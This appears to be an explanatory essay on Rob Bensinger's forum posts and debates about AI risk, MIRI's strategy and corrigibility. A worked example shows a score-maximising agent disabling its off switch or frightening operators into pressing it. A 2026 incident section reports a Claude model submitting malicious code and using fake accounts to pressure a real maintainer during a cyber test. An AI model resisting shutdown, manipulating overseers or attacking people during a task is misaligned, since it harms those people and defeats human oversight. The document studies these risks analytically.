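# Rob Bensinger's LessWrong shortform feed and comment threads on AI risk

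## Who Rob Bensinger is and what his feed and comments contain

Rob Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than people. In a 2026 comment, he wrote that he had "been at MIRI for 13 years", so he started in about 2013. He does much of his arguing about the dangers of AI in short notes and replies to other people on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, started in 2009. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and that supplies a good deal of the money and staff for AI safety.

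Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of it. MIRI's main worry is superintelligence. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people build it with anything like modern methods. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it, retrain it or shut it down, which matters if they have got its goals slightly wrong. Bensinger has passed on Yudkowsky's description of corrigibility as whatever motives would "prevent a system from wanting to kill you" after you failed to build it exactly right.

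MIRI has changed its plan several times. According to its January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into the alignment problem, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with rationality and risks to human survival. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", theoretical work on what it is to reason and act well, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy line of alignment research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed". After two years of regrouping, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023, aiming for an international halt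 to progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Bensinger, who commented on the update before it was published, joined MIRI around the time it turned to agent foundations and has worked there through every change since.

Bensinger states on his profile that his posts and comments give his own views, not necessarily his employer's, unless he indicates otherwise. He adds that he and MIRI "agree about an awful lot". The exception is significant because some of his posts present Yudkowsky's or Soares's views. In December 2022, Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast his praise for OpenAI's decision to publish its approach to alignment, so Bensinger wrote it up and Soares helped edit the post. An essay that followed six days later was largely written by Bensinger, who paraphrased Soares's notes because Soares had no time to put everything into his own words. In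 comments, Bensinger usually marks whose view he is giving. He opens one answer with "I'm not Eliezer, but", and in another he guesses at what Soares might say.

Unlike most commenters, MIRI's staff try to avoid any message that could speed up AI development, and Bensinger calls this one of "the top annoying things" constraining everything he has written.

### How the forums work

Bensinger has a shortform feed on LessWrong, *Rob B's Shortform Feed*, and another on the EA Forum. A shortform feed, which both sites now call "quick takes", is a single permanent page where one user keeps adding notes in the form of comments. A post is an article with its own page, where readers comment and reply to one another, so one post can carry several arguments at once. On the EA Forum, only a feed's owner can start a new note, according to the standard notice above the quick takes of a user named Emrik,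 and the notes also appear on site-wide pages. On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan uses *DanielFilan’s Shortform Feed* to ask others not to start a note there unless he couldn't tell it from something he would say himself. He describes the contents as "more comment-shaped than post-shaped", and has posted an unpolished draft there on legal liability for AI disasters, hoping readers would either adopt the idea or tell him what was wrong with it.

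LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and karma is the resulting score, both for a single item and for a user's whole record. Users with a lot of karma can cast stronger votes. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. In a thread on the value of large populations, Soares had argued that the value of a future need not grow in simple proportion to the number of people in it, since two people might have more fun in the same room. A commenter replied that two rooms with a trillion people each are virtually the same as one room with two trillion, because nobody can know that many people anyway. Bensinger objected that this confuses whether he would enjoy meeting someone with whether it is good for that person to exist, and he found it bizarre that the comment stood at 26 net agreement from 11 votes. The commenter answered that they cared about things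 with some causal connection to their own life. Bensinger then imagined a universe of two planets with no spaceships and said that he would still not be indifferent to someone being tortured on the other one. The commenter reasonably asked what evidence he had that just about everyone shares this attitude.

Reactions are small labels that readers attach to a comment or to a single claim in it. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito values them because they let many people give information without each writing a full reply.

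In May 2025 Bensinger had 22,089 karma on LessWrong. By 17 June 2026 he had 23,244, plus 1,387 on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical work. His LessWrong profile then showed 127 posts, 2,240 comments and 144 edits to the site's wiki. On the EA Forum he had 8,427 karma and 585 comments on 28 June 2026. These counts are rough, because different views of the same LessWrong profile can give different totals, and at least one leaves shortform out of the post count.

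Karma is also a poor guide to how much argument a post drew. Of the twenty posts Bensinger published on LessWrong between December 2021 and December 2024, the one praising OpenAI's openness scored highest, with 302 points, and drew 33 comments. An open discussion page for a series of MIRI conversations scored 119 points and drew 199 comments.

### What he posts

Bensinger's case for his views is scattered partly out of habit and partly because he thinks it rests on many separate lines of evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a standard statement of the argument that AGI will end in ruin, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger wrote one in May 2023, but prefaced it by saying that nobody's actual reason for expecting ruin is a crisp deduction. He sees it as a judgement of probability based on all of the evidence, and someone who thinks this will tend to argue for one line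 at a time, with whoever has just attacked it.

Much of what Bensinger posts is routine communications work. In March 2023 he published corrected transcripts of Yudkowsky's appearance on the *Bankless* podcast because he had found errors in other users' version that could mislead readers. He has collected every numerical prediction about AI that he knew MIRI's leaders had made on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and asked readers for any he had missed. In a discussion of whether to say "intelligence" or "capabilities", he recommended switching between several phrases, because a reader who understands a claim in one wording but not in another will notice the confusion. When a reader pointed out a problem with a paragraph that began "No expert in the world can say", Bensinger confirmed it, explained that a colleague had added the paragraph late and now regretted it, and posted the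 replacement. Some notes are a line long, such as one giving the release date of the film *The AI Doc*.

Other entries contain substantive arguments, often by other people. In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published a list of objections to the usual case for AI risk. One objection was that AI systems learn from examples what human faces look like and produce good faces, so perhaps an AI could learn human values equally well. Ronny Fernandez asked Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky on Twitter what they thought, and Bensinger copied Soares's answer to LessWrong. The answer is four terse fragments, and one reader had to ask what ribosomes had to do with it. On faces, Soares asked to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He seems to mean that a typical example of what an AI had learned to value would be harmless, but a powerful AI would search for the most extreme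 example, where small errors in what it had learned become large.

One commenter thought this confused. If you ask an image generator for its single most probable face, by setting its random inputs to zero, you get an ordinary human face. The commenter guessed that Soares was instead thinking of a search for whatever image a face-recognising network scores highest. So the example supports Soares only if a future AI is more like the search than like the generator, and he gives no reason in the fragment to think so. Fernandez had a separate reply to Grace, which Bensinger also copied over. He argued that people are perfect judges of what is a face but not of which futures are good, so training could reward plans that look wonderful to the people doing the training but are awful. This seems the better argument, since it holds however the image of the face is produced.

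Bensinger has also paraphrased a chat with Soares about how well anyone understands neural networks. Soares thinks that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, has made real progress, but that people who see the advances up close can easily forget how far they still are from knowing what a language model is doing.

Bensinger also posts about neuroscience and consciousness. In September 2019 he used his EA Forum shortform to share a summary of a paper by Barbara Finlay on the neuroscience of vision and pain. In one of his longest LessWrong comments, he defends illusionism, the view that subjective experience, as people ordinarily conceive of it, does not exist. He argues from three premises: the exact redness of red must cause changes in the brain, or the brain could not know about it; physics is well enough understood to rule out causes from outside physics;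 and the exact redness of red cannot be reduced to physics, which is what philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. He concludes that the exact redness of red is not real, and that the brain misrepresents its own workings at the level of raw feeling.

A Twitter user named Hrothgar objected that experiencing an illusion is still experiencing something, and said that the view seemed crazy or nonsensical. Bensinger took this as a sign that he had probably explained it well. Hrothgar then objected that thinking is something people feel, so Bensinger seemed to be using thinking to refute thinking. Bensinger answered that a system can be wrong about itself and still think well. For example, a calculator could perceive its own calculations as "fluffy" and still get the right sum. A LessWrong reader suggested that physical and mental explanations might be two maps of one territory, in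 which case both can be true. Bensinger asked how anyone could have learned the word "qualia", the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, if the contents of the mental map have no effect on what people type. The reader replied that they do have effects, but not ones that reduce to physics, which returned the discussion to Bensinger's second premise. Bensinger admits that his conclusion sounds crazy and says he holds it because the alternatives are worse.

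### Copies of conversations held elsewhere

Bensinger often posts material on LessWrong that he first wrote elsewhere. The comment on illusionism, for example, opens with a note that he copied it from Twitter. A conversation with the investor Balaji Srinivasan about *AI Views Snapshots*, a LessWrong post of December 2023, led him to ask Soares which alignment results Soares would find impressive, and he posted the answer. His 2026 reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, about Anthropic and effective altruism, was first posted on Twitter, before he had seen the discussion on LessWrong. He introduced the copy as much clearer than the "sloppy" tweet that had started the quarrel. In 2025 he posted a private chat with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about a review of MIRI's book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He posted the chat on both LessWrong and the EA Forum,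 where it appears next to another reply that he labelled as copied from LessWrong. Some of his 585 EA Forum comments are therefore also among his 2,240 on LessWrong.

The date on a copied comment shows only that the argument existed by then. The argument may already have been circulating on Twitter or among MIRI's staff for a day or for years, and Soares, Yudkowsky or Fernandez may well have thought of it. So even if the oldest copy one can find is in Bensinger's feed or comments, that doesn't show the argument first appeared there.

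The copies are also sometimes incomplete. In 2025 Bensinger asked Soares for permission to post a chat message about courage in talking about AI. Soares had been urging people to say plainly, at least once, what they think the important problem is, without signalling that the belief is shameful. He complained that readers kept taking this as advice to be brazen or rude. He wrote that this kind of courage is nearly independent of politeness, and sketched a respectful way to tell a senator something the senator does not believe. Bensinger later added a missing part of the message in a comment. In it, Soares took the confusion as a sign that the whole community lacks courage, but conceded that some of it came from his own failure to anticipate how people would read him. The first copy made Soares sound more patient with his readers, and less ready to blame himself, than the whole message did.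 The chat with Shlegeris, by contrast, has gained material. Shlegeris later inserted several paragraphs, labelled as additions, on how he understood MacAskill's review, so the published version contains arguments that Bensinger had not seen when he replied.

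## 2021 and 2022: how hard alignment is and whether MIRI had given up

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky held an online chat with invited guests, who asked him questions anonymously. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked what he would have researchers work on if it were up to him. He replied that he didn't know, that things looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

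Yudkowsky's reasoning was mainly about time. He expected that if a careful company built AGI first, other companies and intelligence agencies would have it within three months to two years, some of them by theft, and that sooner or later one of them would make its AGI too powerful and kill everyone. To prevent this, the careful company would have to use its own AGI to stop the others, and he thought nobody could align a system that powerful in the time available. He suggested preparing for a "miracle", by which he meant some way in which his picture of the world turns out to be wrong.

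### The quarrel over other people's research

Yudkowsky also called most alignment work "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". The researcher adamShimi replied with what he called a rant, explaining that only annoyance could get him past the taboo on criticising MIRI. He thought that other researchers tried far harder than MIRI ever had to explain why their work should matter, and that Yudkowsky judged that work without giving any detail they could use to improve it. He also thought MIRI's own results, mostly about idealised reasoning and decision-making, were nowhere near good enough to justify contempt for everyone else. He had mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute anything. Another commenter suggested that MIRI's core staff at least spend an hour a month working together on problems such as corrigibility and publish the notes, including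 failures.

Bensinger welcomed the argument and called the published chat a preface to much more explanation from MIRI. Someone then wrote to him privately, puzzled that he seemed to have endorsed the rant. He clarified that he hadn't thought it unusually good.

Bensinger first addressed adamShimi's list of promising research. Yudkowsky had liked John Wentworth's work on whether neural networks learn the same concepts as people, and had asked Bensinger to publicise it in MIRI's newsletter. Yudkowsky had also named Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong as doing unusually good work. MIRI was helping to pay Armstrong, and Evan Hubinger, also on the list, worked at MIRI. So the two sides ranked the research similarly, but they disagreed about whether all of it together, MIRI's included, came anywhere near preventing human extinction. Bensinger thought that adamShimi was arguing over how to rank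 work that was all "wildly insufficient". He added that calling work mostly fake is different from calling the people who do it fakers, and that a scientific field becomes unhealthy when nobody may say it is in a bad state.

Bensinger objected most strongly to the charge that MIRI had contempt for experiments. Much of the research MIRI took up in 2017 consisted of software experiments. He thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that researchers try to shape a neural network from outside, by rewarding or penalising what it does, when they need to understand how it works inside. That was why Yudkowsky thought relatively well of Chris Olah, who works on interpretability.

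One commenter told Bensinger that he was misjudging how MIRI looked to outsiders. Most of its published work was about decision theory and logic. It had dropped its one public machine learning project, and the people on it had left. Its newer experimental work was secret. The commenter argued that someone could therefore honestly believe what adamShimi had written, and adamShimi confirmed that he did, with slight caveats. Bensinger apologised if he had implied that this impression was unreasonable, and later apologised to adamShimi for jumping to conclusions. He also agreed that it was mostly MIRI's job to explain its views, rather than other people's to work them out.

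adamShimi said he had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other people's work was worthless and that they were only pretending to care, but he now understood the claim as "this may be interesting, but we are still failing". He published an apology for his tone. Another commenter regretted the apology, calling it "an unhealthy obeisance", and argued that Yudkowsky habitually puts down people who disagree with him and that anger was a reasonable response. Bensinger made the stronger argument about wording, but the complaint about missing detail was fair. He more or less granted it when he said he liked the idea of MIRI giving concrete feedback on particular lines of research.

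### Dire but not hopeless

In December 2021 Bensinger wrote a post for readers who had taken Yudkowsky to be telling them to give up. He said he basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture, but people were rounding off "the situation looks very dire" to "the situation is hopeless", which would mean there was no point in trying. By "dire" he meant that researchers had made very little progress, were nowhere near on track and had no clear path, but that solving alignment still looked like the best chance of a good future.

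He couldn't give a technical argument for hope, because he didn't know how to align an AGI and, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. He offered a list of reasons for hope that he had jotted down for friends in 2018. He warned that the list was one-sided, that MIRI had not vetted it, and that he had since become a bit more pessimistic.

Several of the reasons concern how little anyone knows. Showing that a technical problem is hopeless requires showing that no clever solution exists, which is very hard, and one success is enough even after ten thousand failed attempts. People who think hard and find no solution tend to feel that none exists, when they may just not know enough yet. Few people had tried to solve alignment. Researchers had also told MIRI that some problems were impossible even in principle, and MIRI had then solved them. When a reader asked which ones, Bensinger's examples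 included logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

Other reasons concern the kind of problem alignment is. One project could solve it even if the rest of the world behaved badly, as with the moon landing. Developers who got one early system right could use it to help with everything else. AI companies are racing because of bias and poor information, so they would have every reason to be careful if they understood the danger.

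One item Bensinger had counted as good news was that Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI thought the problem solvable, since they were the kind of people who would drop their research if its chances of success looked too low. By the end of 2021 they had mostly dropped it. He did say that he would now remove a separate item about how good Soares and Yudkowsky felt about MIRI's current research.

One reader thought "hopeless" was a fair summary of the chat, because Yudkowsky's most encouraging line there was "Maybe the horse will sing", and horses can't sing. The reader also argued that "it looks hopeless, but I may be wrong" means no more than "it is hopeless", since everyone knows the speaker may be wrong. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's phrasing, and he did little to weaken it in April 2022, when he announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy and wrote that even a good deal of progress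 might not raise the chance of survival "much above 0%". The objection is weaker against Bensinger, who gave reasons to doubt the pessimistic view beyond the fact that anyone can be wrong.

Another reader said that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind modern AI, and had lost. Bensinger called this "straightforwardly true", but said that MIRI was no more hopeful than before about aligning such networks. He thought people could do it with enough time, but worried that they would have at most a few years between the first AGI and somebody destroying the world with one. In his view, people must first meet that deadline by aligning an AGI well enough to carry out one limited task that stops anyone else from causing a catastrophe. They can then take as long as they like over using AI to make the future good. He wrote that an AGI only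 as aligned as a human would remove nearly all of the risk to humanity's survival, but he didn't expect anyone to build one in time.

Bensinger's reasons for hope are also open to an objection that Soares made a few months later. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the open discussion page for MIRI's published debates, Soares argued that people imagine hopeful futures by listing attractive features without checking that they can go together, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both even and odd. He asked Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, to describe one hopeful future in full detail. Shah answered that he had been concrete whenever anyone asked. He also said that such loose thinking leads to too much hope only in people already biased towards hope, and that a pessimist thinking just as loosely can just as easily miss a solution that exists.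 Bensinger's list fails Soares's test because it describes no particular route to success, but he didn't need one, since he meant only to show that confidence in failure is unjustified.

### What had failed

In 2022 MIRI released a draft Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about what an AGI project would need to be safe, such as strong security, trustworthy leadership and a willingness to keep its research secret. MIRI's staff had wanted to publish it for years but never managed a revision they were happy with. In the comments, Bensinger described Soares and Yudkowsky as "discouraged". They felt their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on.

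This surprised a reader named Mitchell, who had thought MIRI's core project was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He had taken MIRI's work on logic and decisions as groundwork for CEV and assumed it was still in progress.

Bensinger replied that the research had never been about CEV, and quoted an older plan in which MIRI reasoned backwards from a good future. Humanity needs a long stable period to choose wisely what to do with the future. Before that period can begin, somebody must end the danger that any careless group can destroy the world with AGI. The likeliest way to do that is with an AGI that performs a few limited engineering tasks and has no more ability than those tasks require. Its developers would need a lead over their competitors and a thorough understanding of how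 the system works, so they would have to choose a kind of AI that people can understand. MIRI's research was meant to help with this last step by clearing up basic confusions about what good reasoning is.

Bensinger said the research had produced results, but too slowly. Some MIRI researchers were still pursuing the old programmes, but Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped working on them because they expected AGI to arrive first. He noted that neither man had reviewed his account.

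The two had largely given up on their own research, though not on alignment. Bensinger still thought that trying to solve it directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, and he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches so that the field could move to whichever worked. He complained that nearly everyone doing existing research assumed away some part of the problem, for example by supposing that the first powerful systems would be safe by default. He preferred research that would really help if it succeeded, even if success was unlikely, to research that was likelier to succeed but depended on such an assumption. He wrote that MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope in them". He sent engineers to Redwood Research, which had more use for them.

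### Why an AI might resist correction

The plan depends on an AGI that does its limited task and lets people stop it. A small example illustrates MIRI's argument that this is hard. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If left running, it finishes with probability 0.9. If it accepts a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down first, its chance of finishing falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the off switch therefore raises its expected score by 0.18. To act on this, the agent only has to understand what the switch does and have some way to interfere with it. It doesn't have to fear death or want power.

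An obvious fix is to give the agent credit for being shut down, but the result depends on how much. If shutdown scores 1, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening its operators. If shutdown scores 0.5, accepting the risk gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.72 = 0.82, which is still less than 0.9, so the agent prefers to block the button.

The next idea is to set the credit at exactly 0.9, so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares explained in a talk at Google that such an agent behaves as if the button will never be pressed. It will approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build other programs that ignore the button. It might also find a loophole in the definition of "shut down" and stop while another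 program it has started continues the task.

Modest goals don't solve the problem. Soares's example was a robot told to fill one cauldron. Even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become a little surer. He wanted a design in which operators can switch the system off, the system has no incentive to influence whether they do, and it has an incentive to preserve their ability to do so. MIRI had not found a design that met all three conditions.

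The argument is sound for an agent that maximises a fixed score. Training may or may not produce such agents, and Soares himself mentioned looking for systems that don't pursue a score this way.

Bensinger's remarks on corrigibility in this period were mostly about priorities. After he explained the plan to Mitchell, another commenter argued that CEV might be the easier target, because "what this agent wants" is a natural idea with a fairly short mathematical description, while "no undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity. Yudkowsky answered that CEV would be much harder to train into a dangerously intelligent system. Bensinger conceded that corrigibility might turn out to be harder, but didn't believe anyone could get CEV working within a year or two of learning how to build AGI. He thought corrigibility and limited tasks were gambles too, but could succeed under that time pressure.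 He also thought a CEV that was only 95% right carried a far larger risk of creating suffering on an enormous scale.

### Christiano on learning before the critical moment

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano hopes to align AI built with roughly today's methods, but he shares much of MIRI's worry. He thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, and that no existing plan is very likely to work without major revision.

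Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what people can learn from experiments. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when failure would be fatal, but says Yudkowsky wrongly infers from this that nobody can learn anything useful from earlier failures. He thinks researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards they can't yet meet for understanding networks, and study how an AI might come to deceive its trainers before any AI can do so dangerously. But nothing forces anyone to do this work, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

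He also thinks that Yudkowsky infers too much from MIRI's failures. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He therefore considers its failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He compares training to animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect the breeding to work across the present range of human behaviour, and plausibly far beyond it if the friendliest and cleverest people ran the programme carefully.

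I think Christiano is right that MIRI's failure proves little, and Bensinger's 2018 list makes nearly the same point. The off-switch example still holds, because it shows only that the incentive exists, and Christiano's doubts are about whether people can find a remedy.

Bensinger had already answered the point about experiments in the November thread, when a commenter predicted that MIRI would find almost any experiment less informative than the commenter did. Bensinger agreed and gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI puts more trust in reasoning from first principles about what a capable AI will be like, so Yudkowsky can often predict a result and learns little from seeing it confirmed. The second was that when Yudkowsky can't predict a result, he usually has reasons to think it won't carry over to AGI, which MIRI regards as a peculiar kind of AI and not simply more of the existing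 kind.

The commenter offered as a counterexample the question of whether larger networks cope better or worse with situations unlike their training. Researchers had disagreed about it, and he had learned something from the answer, having wrongly guessed worse. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him anything about alignment. An AGI will by definition cope well with new situations, he argued, and the danger is that its abilities will carry over to them better than its good behaviour does. He was more interested in a Redwood project that trained a model to avoid violence, because it might show what the model had learned in place of "nonviolence". But he thought nothing resembling the full problem would appear until it was nearly too late.

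Christiano replies to that last claim that developers will train systems continuously as they become more intelligent, so there need not be a sudden jump from weak systems to dangerous ones. If Christiano is right, people can learn something from each generation of systems about the next, whereas on Yudkowsky's view those lessons stop applying when they matter most. No AGI existed in 2022 to settle the question, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made too few predictions about nearer events for anyone to check his judgement.

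Under Christiano's post, one commenter said they had privately written a similar list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's list came out. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and said that people who disagreed with him should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

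## 2023 and 2024: what language models and government action changed

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what people meant by their requests. Some people thought MIRI's leaders should now expect alignment to be easier than they had said. That October Matthew Barnett (2023) made this case at length in a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He named Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger as the people who should change their minds, and all three replied.

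### Barnett's argument

Barnett writes about what he calls value identification or value specification, which means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. MIRI thought that two things would be hard: specifying such a function, and getting an AI to pursue whatever the function rates highly.
2. MIRI's main reason for thinking the first hard was that human values are complex. In an essay by Yudkowsky, you ask a genie to get your mother away from a burning building and it throws her out, because the wish left out her health. In Soares's cauldron example, the room ends up flooded for a similar reason.
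3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and it does so in words that anyone can read and check.
4. People will therefore soon be able to use a successor to GPT-4 as the function.
5. So the first problem is easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI's leaders should probably think alignment as a whole easier too, even though the second problem remains.

At the top of the post, Barnett stressed above all that he was not saying MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values. He was also not saying that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy. He argued that an AI can understand what people value and still lie about it or keep silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgement to anyone who asks.

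Yudkowsky nevertheless opened his reply by denying that he had ever thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. More relevantly, he argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it must get into the AI's preferences. Getting it into the AI's predictions, he said, helps only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Soares also misread Barnett at first, and apologised for making him repeat himself. A year later, Barnett said that he had been too careless with his language and that readers had predictably misunderstood him.

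### Knowing human values and acting on them

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one because he thought another denial from Soares and Yudkowsky wouldn't help much if readers suspected them of rewriting history. He read the passages as being about what an AI wants, not what it knows. For example, Soares had written in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human" would be no easy task. Bensinger took this to mean that a programmer would have to find the part of the AI's mind that represents what people want and then connect it to the AI's goals.

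He also conceded that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. Barnett had discussed Bensinger's early essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title had become a slogan for MIRI's position. Bensinger said that some of the essay's points were false or confusingly written, and that he had posted it before he worked at MIRI.

When Barnett explained that he meant a function people could actually consult, Bensinger said he now saw how this differed from an AI merely being good at language. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. Barnett replied with an Arbital page that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. According to the page, this "probably solves the whole problem"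 for a superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with what Bensinger said, but it doesn't quite prove Barnett's point either, because the function on the page gets human values exactly right, while Barnett's only has to match an ordinary person.

Bensinger's better argument about what GPT-4 changes was that an AI could always have asked a human what is good. He pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. One reader replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into the AI would share its knowledge and could follow its reasoning. This answers the practical difficulty well, but it doesn't explain why the AI would act on the advice.

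Bensinger says that part is harder because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons too badly to understand human psychology will probably also do badly at astrophysics and economics, so training it to do well at almost any hard subject tends to improve its beliefs about all of them, including human morality. Nothing similar pushes it to value human welfare, since a less moral AI can predict the economy just as well. Developers have to put the right preferences in deliberately, which is harder the more complex those preferences are.

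A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training rewards, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, the AI is under as much pressure to behave well as to learn facts. Bensinger replied by imagining an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI might instead come to want as many digits of pi as possible, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has worked out what its developers want. It would then make diamonds just like an AI with the intended goal, and training would reward both equally. He added that an AI with half of the abilities it needs will tend to acquire the rest, but one with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half.

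1a3orn disputed this last claim, arguing that feedback gets more detailed as the AI improves. For example, an AI that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it may lie to Nazis, will be marked down for the mistake. That seems right for any behaviour the trainers can see and grade. More detailed feedback doesn't help with the pi example, in which the behaviour is already correct and only the motive is wrong. But that example starts from an AI that already has a long-term goal and acts strategically to achieve it, and 1a3orn doubted that training would produce such an AI unless developers rewarded that sort of coherence.

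### Barnett's rejoinder and the demand for predictions

Barnett had anticipated the reply that GPT-4 only knows what people want, and wrote that it "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". Restating his point a year later, he said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to take a slightly wrong goal and pursue it to its logical extreme, and that language models usually don't behave like this. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepted that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He thought it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations the way other things a model learns do. He added that this doesn't immediately show that AIs smarter than people will be easy to align.

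Another commenter agreed with MIRI's account of its past arguments, but thought that current language models do care about people's preferences. The commenter saw the problem as getting powerful AIs to care robustly, so that they still do after running for a long time or under much stronger pressure to get results. This describes the dispute better than the slogan about the genie does, because it doesn't require anyone to deny that GPT-4 is helpful. The commenter said that a model nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs, would change their mind.

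MIRI's side offered few tests like that. One reader asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences, and what evidence would make him more likely to say so if it were true than if it were false. In another thread, a commenter complained that Bensinger and his colleagues make no specific predictions about existing systems beyond those that also follow from standard machine learning theory. Christiano had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky in 2022.

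Barnett asked Soares to name something in moral reflection that people can do and that models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares doubted that the request made sense, but he eventually answered it. He didn't expect one of the coming models, if trained only on data from before 1990, to come up with something like CEV when asked what superintelligent machines should do. This prediction is testable but not very useful, because somebody would have to train a model without decades of text to check it, and Soares himself considered it only a tangential test of the relevant ability.

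Soares also estimated that being able to point an AI at any chosen target is more than 80% of the alignment problem, which leaves less than a fifth for choosing the right target. MIRI could therefore accept everything Barnett says about GPT-4 and still think that most of the problem remains. Yudkowsky counted language models as a small piece of good news, because their use of ordinary language might give people some way to put human sentences at the centre of an AI's thinking. He considered it much worse news that AI had come through deep learning, since nobody can see clearly what such systems are doing inside.

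Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to get so good at language so early. He asked how exactly this early language ability would help if superintelligence were eight years away. One commenter suggested making systems do their reasoning in text that people can read, and told him to spend a timed five minutes thinking about the problem. Bensinger replied that MIRI had been interested in this kind of work too. He thought it had a reasonable chance of being a little useful, but didn't think it solved a major part of the problem.

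### The AISI incident

An incident in July 2026 gives a way to test Bensinger's distinction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI had found no resulting harm.

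In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when AISI asked the model about the attack separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

This is close to what Bensinger described. The model could give the right judgement when asked, but that judgement didn't control what it did. The replay also makes it harder to argue that the model just thought everything was an exercise. Three other incidents mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are weaker evidence on this point. Claude models broke into real computer systems, but Anthropic says their instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, and a misconfiguration had connected them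 to the internet.

Barnett can cite the same answers as support for his own claim, because they are readable judgements that a developer could use, for instance by asking a model about each risky action beforehand and blocking those it condemns. He can also point out that the test was unusual, since AISI had set the model a hacking task without its normal safeguards. iTnews reported the institute's view that these conditions don't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, as one would expect if ordinary training steadily improves behaviour.

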